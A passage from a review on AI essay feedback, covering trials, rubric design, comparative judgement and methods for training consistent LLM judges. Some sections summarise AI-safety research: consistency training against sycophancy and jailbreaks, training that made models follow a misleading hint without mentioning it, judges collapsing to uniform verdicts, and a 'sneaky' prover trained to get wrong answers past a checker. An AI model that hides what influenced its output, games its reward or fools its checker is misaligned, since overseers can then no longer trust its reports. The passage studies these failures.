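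How students use AI may matter more than whether they have it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI to explain things and faded among those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a larger trial with 2,379 undergraduates, found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Tutoring differs from feedback on a draft, but the result is a reason not to assume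 that more AI help means more learning.

### Records from ordinary courses

When feedback is not randomly assigned, differences between students can look like effects of the feedback. In the second period of the web development course, students who had already received hints in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of their final-project steps, compared with 98.1% for the others. Mihaylova and colleagues found that the students who received hints had needed more attempts even on project steps they began before their first hint (a median of 1.5 against 1.0). Students who struggle are probably more likely to get hints, so the lower rate does not show that hints made students dependent.

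*The Brand War* (2026) studies a writing game for learners of English. GPT-4.1 scored the drafts of 19 students, and the average rose from about 66 on the first attempt to about 80 on the fourth and fifth. This rise is misleading because only three students got that far. Students gained an average of 3.7 points from their first attempt to their last, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 5 to a gain of 22. The paper attributes some small drops to natural variation in the AI's scores for nearly equivalent drafts, so some of the small gains must be noise too.

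Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, analysed 2,988 appraisals by 283 Estonian students, who mostly found AI comments on their essays helpful. About a tenth found them unhelpful, and more did so towards the end of the semester. Such ratings can be far more positive than the effects on the work. In the 2024 trial with German tenth-graders, students who received AI comments rated them as much more useful than the control group rated the plain instruction to revise (d = 1.19), but their revisions improved by only d = 0.19.

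### A trial of consistency itself

None of the 52 papers in the Stanford review varied the consistency of the feedback, and no other published trial appears to have done so. The existing trials therefore show the effect of AI feedback whose consistency is unknown. FeedbackWriter ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.05, while Allen, Shanker and Rebello (2025), in *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores*, used a temperature of 0.80 for comments on physics essays. Neither team reports how much the comments would have changed on a second run.

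Some studies come close to isolating the effect of consistency. In the economics trial, assistants who had AI suggestions agreed more closely with one another in their scores, but their comments were also longer and covered more of the rubric. In the trial with trainee teachers, the comparison text never varied, but it also took no account of what each person had written. *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning* (2026) reports that students trusted an AI less when its responses were inconsistent from one iteration to the next. The study did not introduce this inconsistency on purpose, and both groups encountered it.

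The missing trial would give two groups the same model, settings, rubric and instructions. Each student would write several essays, with two drafts of each, and submit every draft at least twice. In the fixed group, the tool would store the score and comments from the first submission and return them whenever the student resubmitted that draft. In the fresh group, it would generate a new score and comments for every submission. The model and settings would be the same, so the feedback should be of the same average quality in both groups, and markers who don't know which group it came from can check a sample. Setting the temperature to 0 for one group would be a poor substitute, since it could also change the quality of the comments.

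The trial could still understate the harm from contradictions. Repeated runs of a judge turn up different faults, so the fresh group would see more distinct advice in total, and the extra information could offset that harm. A third group that got all the distinct points at once would help to separate the two effects. The trial would also miss the harm from advice that reverses between drafts, because the comments on the second draft would be new for everyone.

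It would need three outcomes:

- **An unaided new essay**, which human markers score without knowing the student's group. Using the AI judge would reward students for learning its quirks.
- **Prediction of one's own score.** Students would predict the judge's score for the new essay. The researchers should compare the prediction with the average of about ten runs, because noise in a single score would blur the difference between the groups.
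- **Trust**, measured by ratings and by behaviour. Near the end, the tool could give everyone one planted wrong comment and record who follows it, with an explanation afterwards.

The fixed group might do worse on the last of these. If the judge reports a fault that isn't there, the fixed group sees it every time, while the fresh group may notice that it disappears.

The number of students needed in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That is about 390 students per group for a d of 0.2 and about 1,570 for a d of 0.1. The smaller effect may well be the realistic one, because having AI comments at all improved the German students' revisions by only 0.19.

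Scores from an essay written before the trial would reduce the number of students needed. If they correlate at 0.6 with the final scores, they explain 36% of the variance, and about 250 students per group would be enough to detect an effect of d = 0.2. Dropout increases the number needed. Between 74% and 87% of the economics students took the optional quiz, so a trial that expects to keep 80% would need to recruit about 490 per group without the earlier scores.

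Requiring students to resubmit matters even more. In the writing game, only 11 of the 19 students made a second attempt. If the same share resubmitted here, the rest would never notice any inconsistency. An effect of 0.2 would then shrink to about 0.12 across the whole group, and the trial would need about 1,170 students per group.

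## Writing criteria that a learner can learn

A student trying to work out what earns marks faces a problem that psychologists call multiple-cue probability learning. In a typical experiment, a participant predicts an outcome from several cues. For example, the participant might see a baseball team's batting average and number of fielding errors, guess how many games it won, and then learn the true number. After many teams, the participant may work out how much each cue matters.

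### Learning from outcomes and from explanations

Participants who learn only the true answer after each guess often improve little, because one answer fits many possible rules. For example, if a team won more games than the participant guessed, either cue could be the reason, or the team may just have been lucky.

Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed experiments in which participants also got some explanation. They divided the explanations into three components, shown here with invented examples.

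| Component | Baseball | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Task information: how the cues relate to the outcome | Teams with higher batting averages win many more games | Paragraphs that explain their evidence get higher marks |
| Cognitive information: how the person has been using the cues | You have relied mostly on fielding errors | You have spent most of your revisions on wording |
| Functional validity information: how well the two match | Your guesses follow the real pattern loosely | Your own marks for your drafts follow the judge's loosely |

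The review suggested that task information produced the gains. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) tested this in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. They asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win, and to repeat the task a week later. Before the second attempt, some got no feedback and the rest got one of four combinations of the components. Every group that got task information did better than the group without feedback. Cognitive information alone did not help, and adding either of the other components to task information did not improve results further. The groups rated their feedback about equally helpful and understandable, even though only some of it helped.

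The comparison group in that experiment got no feedback, so the result doesn't show that task information helps more than outcomes alone. In most studies with cues that vary continuously, like a batting average, some kinds of explanation did help more than outcomes alone, according to *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009).

The main exception is *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972). On each of 300 trials, 972 students saw a square or a triangle built from vertical or horizontal bars, predicted whether a left or a right arrow would follow, and then saw the correct arrow. Every 10 or 20 trials, most also saw a message with the weight of each cue, the weights they had been giving the cues, both, or their percentage of correct answers. No message reliably raised the share of correct predictions.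 In the last 100 trials, students who saw only the arrows were right 74% of the time on one version of the task and 71% on the other. They would have been right about 80% of the time if they had always followed the direction of the bars. Castellan concluded that every message except the percentage made students' choices worse, though the effect was mostly confined to the first 200 trials and differed between the two versions.

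This is probably because the messages gave each cue a number, such as 0.64 for the direction of the bars, without indicating whether vertical bars pointed to the left arrow or the right one. In three experiments with similar cues, reported in the 2009 paper, added feedback did help if participants could infer from it which way each cue pointed. The participants then seemed to add up the cues as if each had a steady effect, although the real pattern was more complicated. Castellan also describes a 1971 study by Hammond in which a graph or a verbal description helped when the relation between cue and outcome was curved, but numerical weights did not.

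A score without reasons doesn't tell a student what to change. Adding a weight, such as "Analysis: 40% of the mark", doesn't solve this if the student doesn't know what the judge counts as analysis. The criterion should state which feature of the work affects the mark and whether more or less of it is better. It should also state any limit, such as the point at which sources crowd out an essay's argument, because learners tend to assume that more is better.

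The laboratory tasks were easier than essay writing in one respect, because the experimenter picked out and labelled the cues. A writer has to find the cues in the text, so a criterion must also explain how to find them.

### A procedure for writing a criterion

A builder or teacher can write a learnable criterion in five steps.

1. Name a feature of the work. "Explains how the evidence supports the claim" names a feature, while "strong analysis" gives only a verdict.
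2. Say how to find the feature, in steps that a student could follow with a pen.
3. Describe what the work contains at each level. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, notes that some rubrics describe levels only by amount, from "little if any evident" to "an extremely high level present". A student can't tell from these phrases how much is enough.
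4. Attach two marked examples from different levels, with the reason for each mark.
5. Test the criterion on borderline cases. Two people mark them separately, compare the results and rewrite whatever caused a disagreement.

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric for judging rubrics, which adds two useful checks. Each piece of evidence in the work should count under only one criterion, and the level descriptions should have the same grammatical form, so that a reader can see exactly what changes from one level to the next.

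### Rewriting "strong analysis"

A history rubric might give marks for "strong analysis". A checkable version for a single paragraph could be "The paragraph explains how its evidence supports its claim." The student underlines the main claim, brackets each fact, figure or quotation, and looks for words explaining why a bracketed item makes the claim more likely to be true. Repeating the claim in stronger words does not count.

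| Level | What the paragraph contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A claim without evidence, or evidence without a claim |
| 2 | A claim and evidence |
| 3 | A claim, evidence and a reason why the evidence supports the claim |
| 4 | A claim, evidence, a reason and an answer to another possible explanation |

Here are two paragraphs about an invented seaside town:

The railway brought working families to Marsley. The line opened in 1846, and by 1851 the town had three times as many lodging houses.

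The railway brought working families to Marsley. The line opened in 1846, and by 1851 the town had three times as many lodging houses. Most of the new ones let beds by the night, which suited families on a short holiday better than wealthy visitors who stayed all summer. The railway builders had left by 1847 and the number of houses kept rising, so the builders are unlikely to explain the growth.

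Both paragraphs make the same claim and use the same first piece of evidence. The first is at level 2 because it doesn't explain why more lodging houses mean more working families. Wealthy visitors could have filled them. Its last sentence only restates the claim more forcefully, but that might impress a marker looking for "strong analysis", just as confident wording impressed the AI reviewers that Vasu and colleagues tested. The second paragraph is at level 4 and would be at level 3 without its last sentence, so its writer can see how each addition raised the level.

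Suppose a third paragraph says only that the number of "cheap lodging houses" tripled. The word "cheap" hints at a reason without stating it, so one marker might choose level 2 and another level 3. To make the mark easier to predict, the builder could either add that the reason must have its own sentence or clause, or accept hints and attach this paragraph as an example.

The rewritten criterion requires a reason but not a good one. A student could write that the lodging houses tripled "because more lodging houses means more working families" and reach level 3 with a circular argument. A paragraph showing that two sources contradict each other, or that the essay question rests on a false assumption, could be the best analysis in the class and still only reach level 2. Students who learn the criterion may also start adding a token objection to every paragraph.

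In *53 Powerful Ideas All Teachers Should Know About*, Gibbs describes a marking scheme that was too narrow. The school science question was how to measure the height of a tower with a barometer, and the scheme gave marks only for calculating it from the difference in air pressure. Some students proposed dropping the barometer and timing its fall, or lowering it on a string and measuring the string. These methods would work, but the students got no marks.

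Sadler proposes two tests for such gaps in a set of criteria. The first is to find or write an outstanding piece of work that falls short on at least one criterion. The second is to find or write a piece that does well on every criterion but isn't good. Marsley fails the first test on the paragraph about contradictory sources and the second on the circular paragraph. The builder can fix the second failure by requiring a reason that does more than restate the claim. The first is harder to fix because nobody can list every form that good analysis might take.

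### The objection that expert judgement is partly tacit

Sadler, an Australian education researcher, argues that no fixed list of criteria can fully capture the quality of open-ended work such as essays and designs. Published lists for written work usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from such lists, and that collection was still incomplete. Any rubric is therefore a sample and will miss important strengths or weaknesses in some works. Experts may recognise some qualities without being able to put them into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and held that people acquire it through shared experience.

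Sadler also argues that markers usually form an impression of the whole work while noting particular features, and fill in the criterion scores afterwards, which isn't how students imagine rubrics are used. If the total doesn't match the impression, many markers adjust the criterion scores until it does. Two markers can therefore give an essay the same grade but very different criterion scores, so a student who relies on those scores to decide what to improve may be misled. If a work stands out for a quality that isn't in the rubric, the marker can't officially count it or mention it in the feedback.

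Adding up criterion scores also lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. Bai and colleagues used a four-level essay rubric that gives content 30% of the mark, organization 20%, vocabulary 20% and language use 30%. A fluent, well-organized essay on the wrong topic would get level 1 for content and level 4 for everything else. Its score would be (30 × 1 + 20 × 4 + 20 × 4 + 30 × 4) / 4, or 77.5 out of 100. Sadler points out that an experienced marker might treat answering the question as a condition for getting any credit. Criteria can also interact, and six criteria form 15 pairs that could do so. Designers can write a minimum requirement into a tool as a rule, but they can't easily write in every interaction.

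Sadler's account of how markers behave is based on conversations with academics, not a controlled study. Sadler also acknowledges that when markers judge work as a whole, their marking can drift over a long batch, be biased, and be influenced by the previous essay.

Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, tested experienced markers more directly. They had 24 assessors, six from each of four disciplines, compare and rank five pieces of student work in their discipline, and asked which characteristics they used to tell the pieces apart. Nine of the 20 pieces were one assessor's best and another's worst, while random ordering would produce about ten such pieces. Rankings exaggerate disagreement when the works are close in quality, because tiny differences then decide the order. But the assessors also understood the same criteria differently,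 which better wording may not fully prevent.

Bloxham and colleagues conclude that this variation is inevitable in complex work, and that universities should tell students so. A feedback tool could likewise include a note that its criteria explain only part of the mark, and leave room for a comment on anything important they miss. Incomplete criteria can still be useful, because a student benefits from learning to explain evidence even if the examiner also rewards qualities that nobody has managed to describe.

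### Examples, discussion and comparison

Examples can convey some of what a definition leaves out. The two Marsley paragraphs may teach a student what counts as a reason faster than the instructions do. Sadler agrees that examples, like definitions and contrasts with other criteria, can help students and teachers share the meaning of a criterion. Two examples are enough to show a boundary, but the builder can add a high-scoring paragraph that takes a different approach to provide the variety McCune recommends.

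Discussion helps markers agree. Gibbs points out that studies of marking often keep markers apart, while colleagues who work together discuss examples and gradually align their judgements. In the Oxford law faculty, markers sat in the same room and discussed answers they found hard to grade. Eventually they double-marked only the answers near a boundary between degree classes, and the discussions took less time than double-marking everything. New markers elsewhere could take a couple of years to mark consistently with their colleagues, according to Gibbs, so a student is unlikely to learn a department's standards from a one-page rubric. Gibbs gives no measurements for either claim.

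Comparative judgement does not require defined levels. Assessors see two works at a time and decide only which is better. A statistical model then places all the works on one scale, usually by assuming that the probability of A beating B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their positions on the scale. If A beats B in three comparisons out of four, the gap between them is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. If B also beats C three times out of four, A is about 2.2 above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten.

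Comparing pieces of work removes differences in severity, because a harsh assessor and a lenient one can both prefer the same essay. Combining several assessors' decisions also makes the scale less dependent on one person's taste. But the result is only a position on a scale, and a student learns as little from it as from any other score without reasons. To make it useful for learning, a teacher can ask students to compare two pieces themselves, give their reasons, and then hear why the assessors preferred one. These reasons can also suggest new criteria.

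### Whether rubrics help learners

The strongest reply to the critics is that students who use rubrics tend to produce better work. In *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy*, Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) combined 21 studies that compared students with and without rubrics, and found that those with rubrics did better by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.45 if the bias was moderate and 0.33 if it was severe. At 0.45, the average student with a rubric would rank at about the 67th percentile of students without one.

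The effects varied widely between studies. Given the average effect of 0.57 and the variation that Panadero and colleagues estimate, roughly one new result in six would have a true effect below zero. The numbers of criteria and levels made no significant difference, so adding rows to a rubric is unlikely to help by itself. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) found that in the most successful uses of rubrics, teachers had explained the rubric and how to use it, and students had produced work, received feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised.

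These results don't settle Sadler's objection, which is mainly about whether criteria lead to the right grade. Most of the studies also combined rubrics with other help, such as model assignments or feedback. And if the markers used the same rubric as the students, some of the gain could come from students meeting the listed criteria without improving in other ways. Panadero and colleagues consider the evidence for such narrow compliance weak and largely anecdotal. A rubric that helps students may not help an AI judge. In tests by Corsi and colleagues, a full rubric made one model's marking less accurate, so a builder has to check a rubric's effect on both the students and the AI judge.

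### Letting writers define their own rubric

Bai and colleagues built iRULER to help people write, use and improve rubrics. The user describes the task, names the criteria, and chooses three to six levels and a weight for each criterion. The software can suggest criteria or draft the level descriptions. GPT-4.1 then scores the rubric on how well its criteria fit the task, how distinct its levels are, and how observable the qualities it describes are. The user can click on a level to see why the rubric did or did not reach it, and can ask for a version that would reach it.

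The same design works for essays. A writer clicks on the level an essay received to see why it received that level, or on a higher level to see what is missing. The writer can then request an example of how to reach the higher level, and the example appears as suggested edits to accept or reject.

Bai and colleagues tested the two parts separately, comparing iRULER with two simpler tools. One gave a score, a general comment and a chat box for requesting changes. The other added a rubric with a score for each criterion, but no explanations. In the first experiment, 48 university students revised essays, 16 with each tool. Each student also revised one essay without AI before using the tool and another afterwards. In the second experiment, 36 people each wrote two rubrics from scratch. The table shows the model's average scores out of 100.

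| Measure | Comment only | Rubric without explanations | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from revising with the tool | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Increase in unaided revision gain, after against before | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Final score of rubrics written from scratch | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |

Some of the gains made with the tool come from the model's own writing, because students could accept its edits. The unaided essays are a better measure of learning, and their scores were 3.3 points higher after using iRULER than after using the rubric without explanations. That is less than half of one level on a criterion worth 30% of the mark. The difference was significant with the rubric-based scoring but not when the model scored the essays with a more general prompt. The students wrote the last essay in the same session, so the study cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

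The essay scores were fairly trustworthy. When GPT-4.1 scored 640 other essays five times each at temperature 0, the standard deviation of the repeated scores averaged 1.7 points. Two writing tutors rated 96 of the revised essays without knowing which tool the students had used, and the model's total scores agreed closely with theirs (QWK 0.88). Agreement on individual criteria was lower, at 0.53 to 0.73. The evidence on the rubrics is weaker because the model judged them by the same standards it had used to advise their writers, and no human experts checked those scores.

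Some students still found the essay rubric too general. Its top level for content includes words such as "knowledgeable" and "substantive", which do not describe any feature a student could look for. One student who used the rubric without the explanations said it gave only very general advice.

In a third study, six people wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and then revised the rubric. They did this about twice on average before they were satisfied. One noticed the model correcting grammar under "organization" and decided to restrict that criterion to structure. Another said that using the rubric immediately exposed its flaws, but that judging the rubric and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two".

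The average writing score rose by 10.5 points between the first and last rounds, but the rubrics changed in between, so part of the rise may come from the new criteria. To show how much the writing improved, a tool would have to score the first draft again with the final rubric. A student using such a tool for coursework should also start from the teacher's criteria, because the tool can apply a student's own rubric accurately and still give a high score to work that the examiner would not score highly.

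## Training a model to apply the criteria consistently

Even with clear criteria, a developer needs a model that applies them the same way to every essay. Methods range from changing the prompt, which takes almost no effort, to training several models against one another. Researchers have tested only some of these methods on student work.

### Self-written rubrics and longer reasoning

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test that measures an AI judge's consistency without human labels. It uses 650 questions of the kind people put to chatbots, with six answers to each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. One measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The verdicts may also fail to form a coherent ranking, as when the judge prefers A to B, B to C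 and C to A, so the other measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce one.

The answers in the easy version came from models of very different ability, while all six in the hard version came from the same model. Judging the hard version is therefore more like comparing two drafts of one essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 general-purpose models, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones.

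Feng and colleagues then had a judge write its own rubric for each question and use it for every comparison. On the hard pairs, this reduced conflicting verdicts by 16% and improved the ranking measure by 11%. They concluded that a judge without a fixed rubric changes its criteria from one pair to the next. A marking tool that uses this method should therefore store one rubric per assignment, because writing a new one for each essay would bring the variation back.

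Raising the reasoning setting of one open-weight model from low to high helped slightly. Forbidding any explanation before the verdict made most judges less consistent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, it hurt weaker models most, while some of the strongest stayed stable or improved.

However, a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect result on both measures of a test without labels, because it would never contradict itself. This was not much of a problem among the 13 real models, since those that contradicted themselves more also tended to make more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). But training a model to do well on such a test could teach it to call every pair a tie, which would make it useless as a judge.

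### Fine-tuning on scored work

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on works that already have trusted marks. For each work, the training loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the human mark. The loss is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common version that uses less computation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

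Tonmoy and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models on 1,483 marks that examiners had given for single criteria in handwritten exam answers. The best model's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with the examiner rose from 0.60 to 0.73, and the share of its marks that matched the examiner's exactly rose from 29% to 61%. Adding marked examples to the prompt instead of fine-tuning lowered QWK for every model that gave usable marks.

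The tuned model agreed with the examiner more closely than human markers agreed with one another (average QWK 0.55). This is because the model had learned from that examiner's marks and the other markers had not. A department that tunes a model on one person's marking will reproduce that person's severity and preferences.

Tonmoy and colleagues measured repeat consistency only after tuning, so their study can't show whether tuning improved it. Tuning may not always do so. Suppose markers gave 60 to half of a set of very similar essays and 65 to the rest. A model tuned on these marks would minimise its loss by giving each mark a probability of 0.5, so two runs at temperature 1 would disagree half the time. Training on the average of several markers' marks would remove some of this noise, and running the tuned model at temperature 0 would hide most of the rest.

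On the hard pairs in SAGE, five of six fine-tuned judges contradicted themselves less often than the models they started from. The largest drop was from 82% to 53% of pairs. The exception, JudgeLRM-3B, got worse (from 69% to 76%), possibly because a small model learned flaws in its training data. Even the best of the six contradicted itself on 44% of the pairs, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without such tuning. Switching to a stronger model may therefore help more than tuning a small one.

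The training data can also include comments. Chu and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters to mark and comment on school essays. Models trained on comments that evaluators had rated highly were more accurate at scoring essays than models trained on low-rated comments.

### Penalizing different scores for reworded work

To improve rewording consistency directly, a builder can train on pairs that consist of an essay and a reworded copy. An early version for essays, *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (2024), simply added essays with altered phrases to the training set. A stricter method adds a penalty whenever the two scores differ. If *s* is the score for the original, *s′* the score for the copy and *h* the human mark, a suitable loss for each essay is:

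(*s* − *s′*)² + λ[(*s* − *h*)² + (*s′* − *h*)²]

The first term penalizes inconsistency, the second penalizes inaccuracy, and λ sets the weight of accuracy. An invented example shows why the second term is necessary.

| Essay | Human mark | Judge A: original | Judge A: reworded | Judge B: both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 59 | 61 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 66 | 68 | 60 |

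Judge A's average inconsistency penalty is (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8, and judge B's is 0. Training on this penalty alone would therefore favour judge B, which gives every essay the same mark. The accuracy term averages 20.7 for judge A and 133.3 for judge B. With λ at 1, the total loss is 28.7 for judge A and 133.3 for judge B, so training on both terms favours judge A.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report this failure in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained a model that answers yes/no questions about chest X-rays on pairs of paraphrased questions. Their penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's yes/no probabilities for the two wordings, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. When they trained with this penalty alone, the model soon answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell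 to chance.

With an equally weighted accuracy term and 500 pairs of questions, the share of questions whose answer depended on the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy changed from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference within the range of chance.

A small λ can distort the marks even when it doesn't lead the model to give every essay the same mark. In the invented example, judge B has a lower loss than judge A if λ is below about 0.07. Suppose training could also stretch or shrink judge A's marks around 60 to minimize the loss. If only accuracy counted, the average marks for essays 1 and 3 would be about 19 apart, close to the human gap of 20. The gap would be 16 with λ at 1, and 8 with λ at 0.1. Shrinking the marks is an easy way to make them agree, so a heavy consistency penalty encourages compression. A builder should therefore check the spread of the marks after training as well as their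 consistency.

Where human marks are scarce, directional tests can serve a similar purpose. The tester plants a flaw in a copy of the work and adds a penalty of max(0, 5 − (*s* − *f*)), where *s* is the original's score and *f* is the flawed copy's. The penalty is zero if the flaw lowers the score by at least 5 marks. A judge that gives everything 60 receives the full penalty of 5 on every flawed copy. The method requires only edits that someone has checked, though the judge may learn to spot the planted kinds of flaw and miss others.

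*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a related method to train models that score answers to general questions. A language model rewrites the worse of two answers so that it matches the better one in the qualities that matter but keeps its own surface features. The training set also contains pairs labelled as ties, such as two answers placed under an unrelated question.

A consistency penalty doesn't always help. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports adding one to a small model that sorted users' requests into categories. Consistency fell from 89.4% to 89.0% on one dataset and from 66.5% to 58.8% on another. The paraphrases were made by swapping, deleting and repeating words, which may have changed the meaning. The model's ordinary training had already grouped similar requests together.

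### Training on the model's own answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) avoided the need for labels in a different way. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, they had a model answer a question, then trained it to give the same answer when the question came with an irrelevant cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. The loss is −log of the probability of the original answer, given the question with the cue. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models, this training made the models less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer without lowering their general accuracy.

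For a marking tool, the cue might be a sentence above the essay saying that a tutor thought it deserved a first. The target is the mark the model gave without that sentence. Giving every essay the same mark doesn't minimize this loss, because the targets are fixed before training and differ from essay to essay. But the model also learns to repeat any errors in those targets. Irpan and colleagues note that the method strengthens good behaviour a model already has and teaches no new behaviour, so a model that marks too harshly would continue to do so. The builder could still reduce noise in the targets by using the most common mark from several runs.

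Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that training two open-weight models to copy the whole answer made them less likely to mention a misleading hint, even when they still followed it. The target answer never mentions the hint, so training discourages any mention of it. A tutor's opinion might then influence a student's mark without the comment showing it.

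Imran and colleagues' alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs with and without the hint, so the rest of the reply can vary freely. Suppose the model picks the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without. An answer that follows the hint gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −(0.40 − 0.05) × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14. This method largely preserved the models' tendency to mention the hint. It worked with as few as 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for copying answers, but the model had to produce 128 answers to each version of every question.

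Some differences in the input should change the reply. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, collected about 2,500 pairs of requests that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned, and labelled each pair by whether the difference mattered to the answer. Where it didn't, they penalized the squared gap between the average quality scores of the replies to the two versions, while still rewarding quality. This reduced differences between groups without lowering the overall quality of replies. Writing in a second language shouldn't affect a student's mark for historical argument, but it may be a good reason to give the student more advice on grammar. The builder of a feedback tool would therefore need to label pairs separately for each criterion.

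### Keeping verdicts the same when criteria share a prompt

An LLM judge may apply a criterion differently when the rubric's other criteria are in the same prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules for chatbot behaviour and 500 conversations. Six judges were almost always more lenient on a rule when it was given with the others than when it was given alone.

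Liao and colleagues counted a judge as inconsistent if its overall verdict on a set of rules conflicted with its verdicts on the individual rules, since breaking one rule breaks the set. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. They then trained one model, Gemma 4 31B, by reinforcement learning, in which software gives a reward to each of several answers from a model and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The reward was the estimated probability that the overall verdict matched the original model's verdicts on the individual rules. The share of new conversations with inconsistent verdicts fell from 71% to 38%.

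The researchers also checked whether the trained model was giving the same verdict regardless of what it was judging. It still used all three verdicts ("yes", "no" and "unsure") and changed only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, compared with 36% of its overall verdicts.

This training treats the separate verdicts as correct, which is debatable for long lists of rules. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate calls, it will wrongly report at least one among 57 rules about 44% of the time. Essay rubrics are much shorter and usually add up marks, so a single mistake does less harm. A builder can use the same approach by training the judge to match its average marks from separate calls when it marks all criteria in one call. Students would then get the benefit of separate calls from a single call.

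### Rewards from rubric items

Reinforcement learning can also use a rubric to compute rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a judge decides whether an answer satisfies each item, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. With equal weights, an answer that satisfies 120 of 166 items gets 0.72. The method extends earlier training on tasks with checkable answers, which is equivalent to using a rubric with one item.

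In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this to student essays. Their 166 yes/no items assess the feedback, not the essay. For instance, they check whether the feedback cites evidence from the essay and describes it faithfully. The researchers developed the items with experts and several language models from 50 examples of good feedback. The training data needed a human mark for each essay but no model comments.

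The model wrote its comment first and then its mark, and its total reward was the sum of a reward for each. The reward for the mark was zero if the mark was exact and fell by 1 for every tenth of the score range it was off. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of one point lowers the reward by 2, which is twice the maximum reward for a comment. On a scale from 0 to 60, the same error lowers it by only about 0.17. The balance between marks and comments therefore depends on the marking scale, and a builder should check it for each assignment.

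The trained model reached a QWK of 0.80 on a standard set of school essays. Human judges preferred its comments to those of the untrained model and of a model trained only on marks. These measures cover accuracy and quality, so they don't show whether a student who resubmits an essay gets the same comment.

*A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) also rewards both scores and feedback on essays. Part of its reward is the QWK over the model's 64 most recent outputs. This guards against the model giving every essay the same mark, which always results in a QWK of 0.

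The model that judges whether the items are satisfied can fail in the same way. These methods usually produce about eight answers to each request and learn from the differences between their rewards. If the judge gives all eight the same reward, the model being trained learns nothing from that group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes reporting the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, which would be 100% for a judge that always gives the same verdict.

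The choice of judge matters even when the rubric is fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes training the same small model with each of five judges, all using one rubric. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a set of health questions, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The worst judge produced less than half the gain of the best. A model that gives students feedback can also pick up problems from an inconsistent judge during training.

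### Training a writer and a checker together

The approach that takes the most resources is to train one model to write reasons and another to check them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI developed a version using school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In each round, they trained a small checker to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a "helpful" writer to produce correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a "sneaky" writer to produce wrong solutions that it wrongly accepted. They used the sneaky solutions to train the next checker.

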